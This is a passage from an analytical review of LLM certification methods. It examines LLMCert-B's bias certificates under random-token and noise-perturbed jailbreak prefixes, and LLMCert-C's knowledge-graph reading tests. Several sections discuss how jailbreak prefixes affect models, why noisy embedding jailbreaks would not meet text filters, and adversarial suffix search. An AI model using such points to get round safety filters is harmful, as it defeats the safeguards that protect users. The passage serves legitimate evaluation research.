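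One test used 3,160 sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and measured whether the model identified the physician more confidently when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. The other two looked at the next word after an opening like "accountant is". One measured the average distance from an even split between male and female words, and the other the average lean towards male words.

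For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, short profiles of imaginary product users, and simple paragraphs for English learners. There were 40 occupations, with 30 or 64 texts for each, depending on the model. The researchers classified each text as about a man or a woman by counting pronouns, then calculated the same three measures.

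Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on every trick test. On three writing tasks, each scored on three measures, it was the least biased in two of the nine comparisons. A model picked at random would be expected to be the least biased in three. The four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar pattern.

This is suggestive, but seven models from two families is a small sample. With only three models to rank, chance-level agreement can't rule out a moderate correlation. The published version, *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious and concludes that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as proxies for real-world bias. That seems right, so anyone who uses a swap test to predict something else has to show that it does.

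Results on the realistic tasks also agreed poorly with one another. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced user profiles. If that holds more widely, no single realistic distribution is enough to establish how biased a model is, and each use needs its own test. Lum and colleagues add that they wrote the prompts themselves rather than collecting them from users, so even these tasks only approximate real use.

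The objection seems to apply fully to the Decoding Trust half of LLMCert-B, because few people ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a stereotype. The BOLD half asks for free text, which is closer to ordinary writing. But one of its prompts has the model complete the pivot "Desktop automation refers to software programming" for a male or a female subject, and it's hard to think of a user who would ask for that.

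Demir and colleagues provide more recent evidence that a model can do well on short answers and badly on long ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways, one of which encouraged it to predict the same next words for both versions of a prompt. The model trained this way did well on benchmarks that require yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, but much worse on open-ended responses. Its responses to the two versions started out alike, then diverged and included short demographic phrases. Three other language models judged each response on its own, against a hypothetical swapped version, so the measurement also has weaknesses. The gap is still a reason not to rely on agree-or-disagree prompts alone.

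### How much would the answer have changed anyway?

Language models often change their answers after trivial edits, so a tester who swaps a demographic term and gets a new answer has to check whether an unimportant edit would have had the same effect. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 919 patient descriptions from medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after a change to the patient's gender, and in 14.1% after a paraphrase of one sentence that left the gender alone. The difference is about seven patients and is not statistically significant.

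They address this by pairing every swap with a harmless edit of the same size. For each prompt, they measure the fraction of tokens the swap changes, then have a language model paraphrase the original while changing about the same fraction. The sizes have to match because larger edits change more answers. On one question about whether a patient can manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%.

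Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, a medical benchmark on which Gourabathina and colleagues had reported in 2025 that edits to gender and style influence models more than they influence human experts. The reanalysis covered 100 patient descriptions, three decisions about care, four kinds of edit and two Llama 3.1 models. After correction for the number of tests, 5 of 120 comparisons with the paraphrases were significant. All five were effects of more colourful language on the smaller model, and none involved gender. They also replicated an earlier study of racial disparities in pain treatment, and four of the five significant demographic effects had a matching effect in the baseline.

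DiscrimEval, a benchmark of consequential yes-or-no decisions, gave a similar result. Some demographic changes shifted the log-odds of a "yes" by as much as 1.00, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 demographic contrasts had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase did.

These results don't show that the models were free of bias, because with 100 patients a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes a real effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues make both points and treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the swap from the paraphrase. The method does detect large effects. When they asked the models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% and 96% of the answers.

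A 14.9% rate of changed answers is also a serious fault whatever its cause, because neither the patient's gender nor the phrasing should affect the answers to these questions. If the certificate is meant to show that a model's advice is stable, these cases count as failures. The baseline matters for deciding whether they show gender bias.

LLMCert-B has no such baseline, and its trials are open to the same confusion. At temperature 1.0, a model can give two different answers to the same prompt. On Decoding Trust, Vicuna 13B scored 88.7% without a prefix, which is what the earlier formula gives for a model that ignores the group and agrees with 6% of the statements at random. Vicuna may not have behaved this way, but the score alone can't rule it out. On BOLD, the results without a prefix are less doubtful because almost no pairs failed. Many more failed with jailbreak prefixes, and it is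 unclear how many of those pairs would also have failed if both prompts had said "male".

Finding out would be cheap. The tester could certify each pivot a second time with the same demographic term in both prompts:

excess failure rate = Pr(failure with different terms) − Pr(failure with the same term)

This separates the effect of the swap from the randomness of the model's sampling and from prefixes that make the model insult everyone, but not from the effect of rewording a prompt in general. Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model on MedPerturb exceeded sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. A third certificate, with a small harmless rewording in place of the swap, would provide that comparison.

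### What a controlled swap can isolate

The main argument for swapped prompts is that they isolate a cause, which observed traffic can't do. In a chatbot's logs, women with back pain might be told to see a doctor more often than men, but those women might also be older, describe different symptoms, or word their questions differently. If a tester changes only the gender in a message, those other factors stay the same, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the edit.

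The difference in output comes from the edit, and not necessarily from the group. Yang and colleagues point out that a change of gender in a prompt is always made with particular words, which have their own associations and frequencies. They connect this to a known problem in causal inference, where a treatment exists in several versions with different effects, so "the effect of the treatment" has no single value. Drawing from several terms for each group would at least average over the versions.

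An experiment by Demir and colleagues shows both the method's strength and this limit. They tested a reward model, which scores responses during a language model's training, by having it score the same response under two versions of a prompt, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt. The score was higher under the "white" version in 69.0% of the race comparisons and under the "male" version in 73.8% of the gender comparisons. Random sensitivity to wording would probably not favour one side so regularly. However, the race comparisons rely on the words "black" and "white", which have many uses unrelated to people.

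These pairs can also be both controlled and realistic. Many of them started as requests from public datasets, and researchers can swap the term in logged prompts just as well as in templates. The swap measures how much the term matters for a given prompt, and the logs supply the weight that each prompt should have in the average.

The clearest real effect comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues gave 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and asked for each person's profession. Swapping a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 0.6. They had predicted this direction, and the effect was far too consistent to be chance. Yet on Qwen3-32B the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the models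 usually gave one profession such a high probability that a small shift didn't change the answer.

An LLMCert-B-style certificate would almost certainly miss this effect. Its detectors return only a yes-or-no result for each pair, and even if none of 50 draws fails, the certificate cannot rule out failure rates up to 7.1%. Missing the effect would do little harm if the model were used only to distinguish professors from nurses. But if the same model ranked applicants with nearly equal qualifications, a shift of that size could determine who ranked first.

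## Random tokens and random noise as prefixes

The simplest prefixes in LLMCert-B are gibberish. The sampler picks a token uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary V and repeats this q times, so every string of q tokens has the same probability:

Pr(prefix) = 1 / |V|^q

The experiments used q = 100. Chaudhary and colleagues chose this distribution because earlier work on jailbreaks had found meaningless strings that get past a model's safety training. The best-known ones come from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, whose program changed tokens step by step to make a harmful answer more likely. Those strings look random, but unlike uniformly drawn tokens, they were found by a search.

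### Results for random tokens

On the BOLD sentence openings, the average interval was 0.92 to 1.0 or 0.93 to 1.0 for each of the nine models. These averages are at or just below the best result that 50 draws can give. An average lower limit of 0.92 could arise if one certificate in four contained a single failure, a failure rate of about 0.5%. The same pairs passed more than 99% of the time with no prefix, so adding 100 random tokens changed very little. Varying the prefix length also had no significant effect on Mistral 7B's bounds.

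On Decoding Trust, six of the nine models did about as well. The exceptions were Vicuna 13B at 0.71 to 0.92, Llama 2 7B at 0.79 to 0.96, and Vicuna 7B at 0.85 to 0.97. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that Vicuna 13B is not robust even to incoherent changes to the prompt. But Vicuna 13B passed only 88.7% of the time without a prefix, so a large part of its shortfall did not come from the prefixes. Llama 2 7B is a clearer example of sensitivity to incoherent changes, because it passed 97.5% of the time without a prefix.

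Even there, the prefix may have made the model more erratic without making it more prejudiced. Random agreement could produce such scores, as it could for the results without a prefix. A model that agreed with a random 10% of the statements, whichever group they named, would pass 82% of the trials, which is the middle of Vicuna 13B's interval.

### Noise added to the embedding

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it looks up in a table covering its whole vocabulary. For their second kind of random prefix, Chaudhary and colleagues took the embeddings of a well-known jailbreak and added uniform random noise to them. The noise in each number was at most 2% of the largest embedding value.

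A typed prompt can only use vectors from the table. With 32,000 tokens, that allows 32,000 vectors at each position, and adding a small amount of random noise to one of them will almost never produce another. The noisy prefixes therefore generally match no text that a user could type. The tester also has to feed the vectors into the model directly, so the test works only on the five open models.

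The table compares the noisy jailbreak with the same jailbreak left unaltered:

| Model | BOLD, unaltered | BOLD, with noise | Decoding Trust, unaltered | Decoding Trust, with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 89.4% | 0.73–0.89 | 100.0% | 0.88–0.97 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | 76.2% | 0.51–0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 0.93–1.0 | 100.0% | 0.92–1.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.7% | 0.93–1.0 | 100.0% | 0.93–1.0 |
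| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 0.30–0.52 | 72.9% | 0.46–0.73 |

Mistral's interval on BOLD, 0.30 to 0.52, is the lowest in the table. The noise does not seem to be the reason, because the unaltered jailbreak gives 41.0%, the middle of that interval, and changing the amount of noise had no significant effect on Mistral's BOLD bounds. The noise may matter more on Decoding Trust, where the middles of Vicuna 13B's and Mistral's intervals are 12 or 13 points below the unaltered results.

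Chaudhary and colleagues added noise to test whether altered versions of a jailbreak would still succeed, because developers can easily recognise and block the few manual jailbreaks that work well. The Mistral result does show that the jailbreak doesn't depend on its exact numerical form. But the noisy prefixes are vectors, so a filter that looks for known jailbreaks in a user's text would never encounter them. Rewording the jailbreak would test the concern more directly. People who run an open model on their own machine could supply such vectors, but they would have little reason to choose them at random.

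### Do random prefixes cover undiscovered jailbreaks?

Chaudhary and colleagues point out that the random-token distribution gives non-zero probability to "discovered and undiscovered jailbreaks" of length q. This makes the certificate sound like a guarantee against attacks that nobody has thought of.

The first premise, that every string of q tokens can occur, is true by construction, but it applies only to strings of exactly q tokens. A longer jailbreak cannot occur, and manual jailbreaks are typically long.

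The support includes every jailbreak of length q, along with every other text of that length, such as a passage from a cookbook. Being in the support is therefore not enough to say that the certificate covers a given kind of prompt.

The argument fails at its last step, from being in the support to being covered by the certificate. A prompt affects the success probability only in proportion to its weight. If a trillion of the roughly 10^450 possible prefixes were jailbreaks, their combined weight would be about 10^−438. A model that failed on all of them would have a success probability only that much lower than a model that resisted them all, while the best possible certificate is 0.07 wide. Shorter prefixes don't help much. With q = 20 there are about 10^90 strings, and a trillion jailbreaks would have a combined weight of about 10^−78, which is still too small for anyone to run enough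 draws to expect to see one.

Nobody knows how many jailbreaks there are, and there may be far more than a trillion. If fifty random draws produce no failure, jailbreaks probably make up less than 7.1% of all strings. But an attacker needs only one, and the certificate limits only their share. Since 7.1% of all 100-token strings is more than 10^449 strings, even a perfect certificate is compatible with that many working jailbreaks.

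Chaudhary and colleagues state a more modest conclusion, that the certificate indicates the expected bias for a random prefix of length q. This is correct, and would still be correct if no jailbreaks of that length existed.

### Looking for rare failures

Random sampling can miss rare failures even in tiny networks. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring a network by the probability that a random input violates a property. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still builds on their definition. One of their test networks takes six numbers as input and predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties, 172 had at least one violation in the permitted range. Plain random sampling with 10 billion draws found no violations for eight of those 172.

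Their own method, adaptive multi-level splitting, found violations of all 172. It gives each input a score for how close it comes to a violation and works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of random inputs and keep the tenth with the highest scores.
2. Refill the batch with copies of these, and move each copy about at random without letting its score fall below the level reached.
3. Repeat until the batch contains violations, then multiply the fractions that survived each round to get the probability.

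Ten rounds that each keep a tenth reach events with a probability of 10^−10, using only 10,000 inputs in each batch.

LLMCert-B could not use this method without changes, because its detectors return only yes or no, and the method needs a score that shows when a prompt is getting closer to a failure. For open models, the model's probability of starting a harmful answer might serve as that score. The estimate would still be a probability under uniform sampling, though, and a jailbreak is equally useful to an attacker who has it whether its weight is 10^−438 or 10^−3.

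### Random and chosen perturbations in image classifiers

Researchers had already found that an image classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise yet mislabel an image after a tiny, carefully chosen change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much more random noise than carefully chosen change a classifier should tolerate.

Treat an image as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each number in it. Suppose the nearest point with a different label is at distance r, and the boundary between the labels is flat. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary crosses it after a distance r. Movement in any other direction makes progress only in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, and the cosine is typically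 about 1/√d. So the distance needed in a random direction is about

√d × r

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so random noise has to be nearly 400 times as large as the best-chosen change. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this relation also holds approximately for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. The relation fitted their measurements on real networks well.

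They also considered an attacker who can search freely within a random subspace of m dimensions. The distance drops to about √(d/m) × r. When m is 1% of d, that is only ten times the worst-case distance, so even a heavily restricted search removes most of the protection that randomness provides.

This doesn't carry over exactly to prompts, because tokens are discrete and nobody has shown that a language model's boundary between safe and unsafe answers is nearly flat. It still explains why noise can be such a weak test, and the embedding prefixes are the closest parallel.

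Some evidence also supports random testing. Baluta and colleagues measured, for each image, the largest noise level at which fewer than about one random perturbation in a thousand changed the label. They compared this with the smallest perturbation that each of two standard attacks needed to do so. Across 25 images per network, the average correlation was 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for the other. This suggests that images that tolerate more random noise also tend to be harder to attack.

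This is compatible with Fawzi's result, because if one distance is always 400 times the other, the two are perfectly correlated, yet the larger still greatly overstates the safety margin. Baluta and colleagues also sketch an example in which the two measures rank two classifiers in opposite orders. The first classifier's nearest error is further away than the second's, but errors make up a larger share of the surrounding points. The second classifier would be easier to attack, while random noise would cause more errors in the first.

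The correlation depends on being able to increase the noise until errors appear. The random-token certificates use a fixed setting at which models almost never fail, so on BOLD they cannot be used to predict how models respond to attacks. All nine models have nearly the same interval there, but with the unaltered jailbreak Mistral passes 41.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 50.2% and GPT-4 99.9%. On Decoding Trust, the order reverses for some models. With random tokens, GPT-3.5's interval is 0.93 to 1.0 and Llama 2 7B's is 0.79 to 0.96, but with the jailbreak GPT-3.5 passes 56.7% of the time and Llama 100%. The jailbreak is the kind of prompt an attacker would try, though a single jailbreak is not the worst case for either model.

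A general inequality lies behind these examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, prove that

worst-case robustness ≤ lowest robustness over a family of noise distributions ≤ robustness under any one of them

If the family includes every distribution, the first two are equal, because one of the distributions puts all its weight on the worst perturbation. A good result under uniform noise is therefore only an upper limit on how well the model does against an attacker. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in training. Across 229 image models, training against worst-case perturbations usually improved robustness to random ones too, but training for random ones did not similarly improve worst-case robustness.

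### Who sends gibberish?

The certificate supports the claim that, for most of the models and pivots tested, putting 100 random tokens in front of a request rarely leads the detector to report bias. Whether this matters depends on who sends such prompts.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, justify random testing by observing that real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. Webb and colleagues likewise recommend their measure for failures that arise by chance, and warn that it may not suit a setting with an effective adversary. Every camera sensor adds noise, which can cause such chance failures. Wang and colleagues mention both sensor noise and unsophisticated attackers who try random perturbations by brute force. They add that the true noise distribution is rarely known, and that the usual uniform and Gaussian choices are only illustrations.

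Corrupted text is the closest equivalent to sensor noise in a prompt. A program may read a file with the wrong character encoding, or extract text from a damaged document and paste it above the user's question. A model that became abusive after reading such text would have a defect. But these faults don't produce tokens drawn uniformly at random. An encoding error tends to repeat the same few wrong characters, whereas uniform sampling picks a rare word fragment as often as a comma. A developer worried about corrupted input could collect examples and draw prefixes from them, which LLMCert-B allows.

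Automated probing fits the uniform distribution better. Someone who sends random tokens is drawing from almost exactly the certified distribution, so the interval applies to each attempt, though not to the whole series. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 random prefixes would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one failure. But at that rate an attacker might do about as well by sending the plain request 1,000 times, since some of the models failed about that often on BOLD with no prefix.

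## Questions generated by walking a knowledge graph

The prompts in LLMCert-C contain real facts, unlike prompts made of random tokens. Chaudhary and colleagues turn a chain of facts from a database into a question, then put it in a prompt with the text needed to answer it and a list of possible answers. The abstract of the version that appeared at the machine learning conference AISTATS in May 2026 describes the prompts as realistic (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*).

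### From a path to a prompt

A knowledge graph is a database of nodes and edges. A node stands for a thing, such as a person, a film or a disease. An edge runs from one node to another and names the relation between them. For example, an edge labelled "actor" might run from Chandler Bing, a character in the sitcom *Friends*, to Matthew Perry. The knowledge graph Wikidata5m has about 5 million nodes, one for each Wikipedia page it covers. Each node comes with the page's opening summary and a list of alternative names, called aliases. Relations have aliases too.

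Anyone who follows edges from node to node traces a path. To turn a path into a question, name the start and the relations, and ask for the end. Researchers call these questions multi-hop, with one hop for each edge. The example in the LLMCert-C paper has three nodes and two hops: Chandler Bing, Matthew Perry, and Perry's date of birth. The sampler builds a prompt in six steps:

1. Draw a path length from two to five nodes, each equally likely. In the example it is three.
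2. Start at a fixed node and follow randomly chosen edges until the path is long enough.
3. Check that the same relations, followed from the same start, lead to only one answer. If they lead to several, discard the path and try again.
4. Write the question, choosing randomly among the aliases.
5. Collect the texts of the nodes on the path, add the text of a misleading node (a distractor), and shuffle.
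6. Add the answer options in random order.

Step 4 writes the question in arrow notation rather than as an English sentence, so the example reads "Chandler Bing→(actor)→(birth_date)→?". Every prompt includes two worked examples that show the model how to read this notation.

A distractor is a node off the path that the model could reach by following the right relation from a node on the path. Suppose the graph also listed a child actor who played Chandler Bing in a flashback. The prompt could include text about him, and a model might look for his birth date instead of Perry's. But if the graph contained his birth date too, the question would have two answers and step 3 would reject it. A distractor must therefore either be a dead end in the graph or lead to the same answer.

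The last hop can't have a distractor, because any other node reached by the final relation would be a correct answer. One-hop questions therefore have no distractors. If the four lengths are equally likely, about a quarter of the prompts in the distractor experiments contain only shuffled text.

When a prompt is too long for the model, the sampler trims it. It keeps the sentences that support the path, then adds sentences about the answer options, and fills any remaining space with other text. The prompt therefore always includes the material that is supposed to contain the answer.

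The list of options starts with the right answer. The sampler then adds distractors, other nodes on the path, and finally random nodes linked to the path, until the list is long enough. The worked examples have five options. The model must begin its response with the number of the option it chooses, and a short program checks whether that number is right.

### A fixed start or a fixed pattern

Each certificate on Wikidata5m is entity-centred, meaning all its questions start from the same node. One of the 50 certificates, for example, covers questions that start from the film *Batman Begins*. Chaudhary and colleagues justify this design with uses such as learning about one topic or getting help with a text about it.

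The certificates on PrimeKG, the medical graph, are relation-centred, which means the pattern of relations stays the same while the sampler varies the drugs and diseases. Chaudhary and colleagues wrote nine patterns by hand to represent common clinical reasoning. In one, the answer is a drug that treats one of a patient's two diseases and is contraindicated for the other. In others, the answer is a drug that treats a disease caused by some exposure, or a disease that fits a list of signs and symptoms. These patterns can branch, so the answer may have to satisfy two conditions. The questions are in ordinary English.

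The relation-centred design seems closer to how people use a deployed system. A hospital tool might receive the same kind of question about many patients, so a certificate for that kind of question would be directly useful. Few people ask thousands of different questions about one film, so a certificate for *Batman Begins* is useful mainly as part of an average over many entities. The value of that average depends on how the entities were chosen.

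At 250 draws per certificate, a model answers 12,500 questions on Wikidata5m and 2,250 on PrimeKG for each kind of prompt.

### The fall with distractors

Chaudhary and colleagues certified each model on clean prompts and again on noisy ones with distractors and shuffled text. These are average intervals from the April 2025 version of the paper, for models released in 2024:

| Model | Wikidata5m, clean | Wikidata5m, noisy | PrimeKG, clean | PrimeKG, noisy |
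| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.72–0.83 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.50–0.63 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.39–0.52 |

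Every model did worse on noisy prompts than on clean ones, on both graphs. Chaudhary and colleagues also write that the upper limits for noisy prompts are consistently below the lower limits for clean prompts. That is true of most models on Wikidata5m but not of Llama 1B, and on PrimeKG the two intervals overlap for Gemini 1.5 Pro and two of the Llama models.

Its cause is less clear, because the two kinds of prompt differ in more than the distractor text. In the noisy prompts, the sampler also shuffles the passages and offers distractors as wrong answers. In the clean prompts, it removes sentences that state other facts of the same kind as those in the question. When the question is about a birth date, for example, the sampler tries to leave no other birth dates in the text. This makes the clean prompts unusually easy, because most documents that mention one date also mention others.

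Some experiments in the paper's appendix suggest that the filter may matter a lot. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average interval on clean Wikidata5m prompts is only 0.46 to 0.58 in the appendix, against 0.72 to 0.83 in the main results. Its interval on noisy prompts is 0.42 to 0.55, almost the same as in the main results. Noise therefore lowers the interval by about 28 points in the main results but only about 4 in the appendix. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The appendix also mentions a model and a type of specification that are missing from the main results, so these experiments may come from an earlier version of the sampler, perhaps one without the filter. If so, most of the 28-point fall would reflect how clean the clean prompts are.

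The position of the distractors made no visible difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the same average interval whether Chaudhary and colleagues favoured distractors near the answer, favoured those near the start, or treated all positions alike. But only paths with at least four nodes have more than one position for a distractor, so the setting could have affected only about half of the questions, and a modest effect would be easy to miss.

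More recent models still make mistakes on graph questions surrounded by irrelevant text. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark that puts graph questions in long prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 74% of multiple-choice questions correctly at a low reasoning setting. Its accuracy was 63% (95% interval 46% to 78%) when the irrelevant text came from books and 84% (71% to 92%) when it came from Wikipedia. The intervals overlap, so these results don't establish that the type of text matters. The questions differ from those in LLMCert-C, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores.

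### Path length

The decision to make all path lengths equally likely can change the result as much as the distractors do. Take an invented start node with 10,000 paths:

| Nodes in the path | Number of paths | Answered correctly | Weight if lengths are equally likely | Weight if paths are equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6,000 | 90% | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 80% | 25% | 30% |
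| 4 | 800 | 70% | 25% | 8% |
| 5 | 200 | 50% | 25% | 2% |

With equally likely lengths, the success rate is

0.25 × (90% + 80% + 70% + 50%) = 72.5%

With equally likely paths, it is

0.60 × 90% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.08 × 70% + 0.02 × 50% = 84.6%

Under the first rule, each five-node path has 30 times the weight of each two-node path.

The direction of the difference depends on the graph. If every node has several outgoing edges, the number of paths normally grows with length, although the check for a unique answer removes many of the longer ones. If the counts in the table were reversed, with 200 two-node paths and 6,000 five-node paths, sampling all paths with equal probability would give 59.2%.

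Neither rule is based on how people ask questions. Perhaps most people who look up a fact ask a one-hop question, so the relevant figure would be near 90%. Someone using a research assistant to trace connections between companies might mostly need longer paths. As with the driving scenes, a separate interval for each length would let both readers apply their own weights. Chaudhary and colleagues partly did this by plotting bounds against the number of hops for some models. GPT-4o's results on clean and noisy prompts get closer as the path gets longer, and distractors reduce performance most at two hops, the shortest length at which they can occur.

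Once the path length is fixed, a path must still be chosen. The paper's main text describes listing all the paths from the start node and drawing one, while the appendix describes a walk that picks one edge at a time. As with the drug question in Lumos, the two methods give paths different probabilities even if every choice is uniform, because the walk is more likely to produce paths through nodes with few outgoing edges.

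The descriptions also give different lengths. The main text uses two to five nodes, the pseudocode draws a number starting from one, and an estimate of how many questions exist uses a maximum of four. The paper alone doesn't show which program produced the scores, though the released code could.

### The static test set

Chaudhary and colleagues compare their certificates with a conventional benchmark they built by drawing 50 questions from each specification. The benchmark uses one fixed name for each entity and relation, with no distractors or shuffling. GPT-4o scored 0.88 on the Wikidata5m questions and 0.99 on the PrimeKG questions. Because such scores were close to or above the average upper limits of the clean certificates, the researchers suggest that static benchmarks inflate performance.

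On Wikidata5m, every model's benchmark score was 1 to 5 points above the middle of its clean interval. But the two tests used different prompts. The certificates drew names at random, so they included obscure aliases that the benchmark left out. The benchmark also drew subgraphs "uniformly". If that means each path was equally likely, short paths had more weight than in the certificates, which alone could raise a score, as the invented example shows. Neither difference depends on whether the questions are fixed in advance or freshly drawn.

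A fixed set of randomly drawn questions also supports a confidence interval. A model that answers 44 of 50 questions correctly has a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.76 to 0.95. The certificates have the advantages of more draws and fresh questions, but these don't establish that a benchmark score of 0.88 is inflated.

### Which entities and which answers

Chaudhary and colleagues chose the 50 starting nodes on Wikidata5m from the 2,000 nodes with the most outgoing edges and from nodes with more than 2,000 others within a few hops. The resulting specifications contain about 3 × 10^15 questions each on average, partly because nodes and relations have aliases. A question about a five-node path includes the starting node and four relations, so if each had ten names, the sampler could produce 100,000 versions of the same question.

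This selection could make the questions easier or harder. A well-connected entity is probably better known, so a model may remember the answer from training, but it also has more related entities that the model could mistake for the answer. The average over 50 such entities could be higher or lower than the average for the entities people ask about, which the LLMCert-C paper has no data on. A company with a log of questions could match them to nodes in the graph and weight each node by how often it came up.

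*KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) starts from a topic instead of an existing graph. It uses a language model to build a small knowledge graph about the topic from outside sources, then generates multiple-choice questions from that graph. A tester can choose subject matter that suits the intended users, but the method doesn't determine how often each fact should come up. Any mistake in the graph also carries over into the questions.

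LLMCert-C requires each question to have a unique answer, which excludes another large group of questions. Many people want a list, such as every film by a director or every drug that treats a condition, and LLMCert-C can include such a question only if the list has one item. Chaudhary and colleagues also delete the relations "instance of", "subclass of" and "part of" from Wikidata5m because they produce ambiguous questions, but people ask about these relations when they want to know what kind of thing an unfamiliar word refers to.

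Multiple choice makes scoring simple but changes the task. If a model knows the answer to a fraction a of the questions and guesses among five options on the rest, its success rate is

p = a + (1 − a)/5

A success rate of 0.68, the middle of GPT-4o's noisy interval on Wikidata5m, would then correspond to knowing the answer 60% of the time. The conversion is rough because a model misled by a distractor does worse than one that guesses. Llama 1B's noisy interval of 0.22 to 0.33 is barely above the 0.20 expected from guessing.

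A model may also find the right option without following the path. In the Chandler Bing question, the wrong options might include Perry and the child actor, leaving the correct answer as the only date. Chaudhary and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts on PrimeKG by making all the options the same type, but they describe no such rule for Wikidata5m.

The response format has the opposite effect, because a model must state its choice before explaining it and so can't write out its path through the graph first. When Chaudhary and colleagues let Phi-3 3B reason step by step before answering, its average interval rose from 0.34–0.46 to 0.45–0.57. They didn't do this in the main experiments because the responses used five to eight times as many tokens. Many current models reason before they answer, so the 2024 scores probably understate what a user would get now from the same questions.

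### When the graph is wrong

A sampler of this kind takes its answers from the graph, so errors in the graph can cause scoring errors. How much they matter depends on what the certificate is meant to measure.

PrimeKG has no descriptive text, so Chaudhary and colleagues generate a sentence for each edge from a template, in the style of "drug A is an indication for disease B". If an edge is false, the prompt and the answer key contain the same error, and a model that relies on correct medical knowledge instead of the prompt fails. This is appropriate for a test of reading, but not for supporting a claim that the model gives safe advice about drugs.

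The template sentences probably also explain why the clean PrimeKG scores are so high. A model only has to combine a few statements that use the question's vocabulary. Clinical notes and journal articles rarely state facts this way, so a score of 0.97 to 1.00 here is weak evidence that a model could find the same facts in those texts.

On Wikidata5m, the supporting text comes from Wikipedia and may not support the edge. Chaudhary and colleagues keep an edge if a sentence in one entity's text mentions the other entity, assuming that the sentence supports the relation. But a sentence saying that two actors appeared in the same film doesn't show that they were married, even if the graph correctly records the marriage. The model would then have to recall the answer from training or guess.

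They drop edges that have no such sentence, but a dropped edge can be true, and removing it may leave the graph with only one answer to a question that really has two. The check in step 3 would then pass the question. If the other answer appeared among the options as a random related node, a model that chose it would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

In the Lumos version of the drug question, Chaudhary and colleagues partly guard against this by excluding a drug from the wrong options if the graph shows that it also treats the first disease and is contraindicated for the second. The rule doesn't exclude correct answers that are missing from the graph. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025), which generates questions from a graph of guidelines on childhood illness, has a looser rule. For a treatment question, it draws three wrong options from the treatments for all conditions in the same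 age range, excluding only the answer in the key. As the formula is written, a second valid treatment for the same condition could appear as a wrong option.

Let e be the share of questions with a faulty key, a the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and b the probability that it picks the keyed option on a faulty one. The measured success rate is

p = (1 − e) × a + e × b

With e = 10%, a = 95% and b = 20%, p is 87.5%. More draws would not correct this, just as they would not correct a detector's errors.

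The results roughly limit how common this problem can be. On clean PrimeKG prompts, the best models have average intervals of 0.97 to 1.00, which would hardly be possible if more than a few percent of the keys disagreed with the text. On Wikidata5m, no model's average interval goes above 0.89. Faulty questions could account for some of that shortfall, but the paper gives no human accuracy to help separate their effect from that of the models' mistakes.

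Other work suggests that automatically generated questions need checking even when they are based on a graph. *GraphCert* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes questions about a graph and a program tests whether the graph supports them. The checks rejected 36% of the candidate questions in the healthcare domain and 35% in the literature domain. These figures are not estimates of LLMCert-C's error rate, because templates leave less room for mistakes than free writing, and the checks may have rejected some valid questions.

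The prompt itself can contain errors. In the PrimeKG prompt printed in the LLMCert-C paper, one of the two worked examples gives the answer as option 2, although the entity it names is option 4. Answers are scored by option number, so if the models received the example in this form, every PrimeKG prompt demonstrated an answer that would be marked wrong. The larger models evidently performed well despite the error, but it may have lowered the smaller models' scores.

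### How realistic are the prompts?

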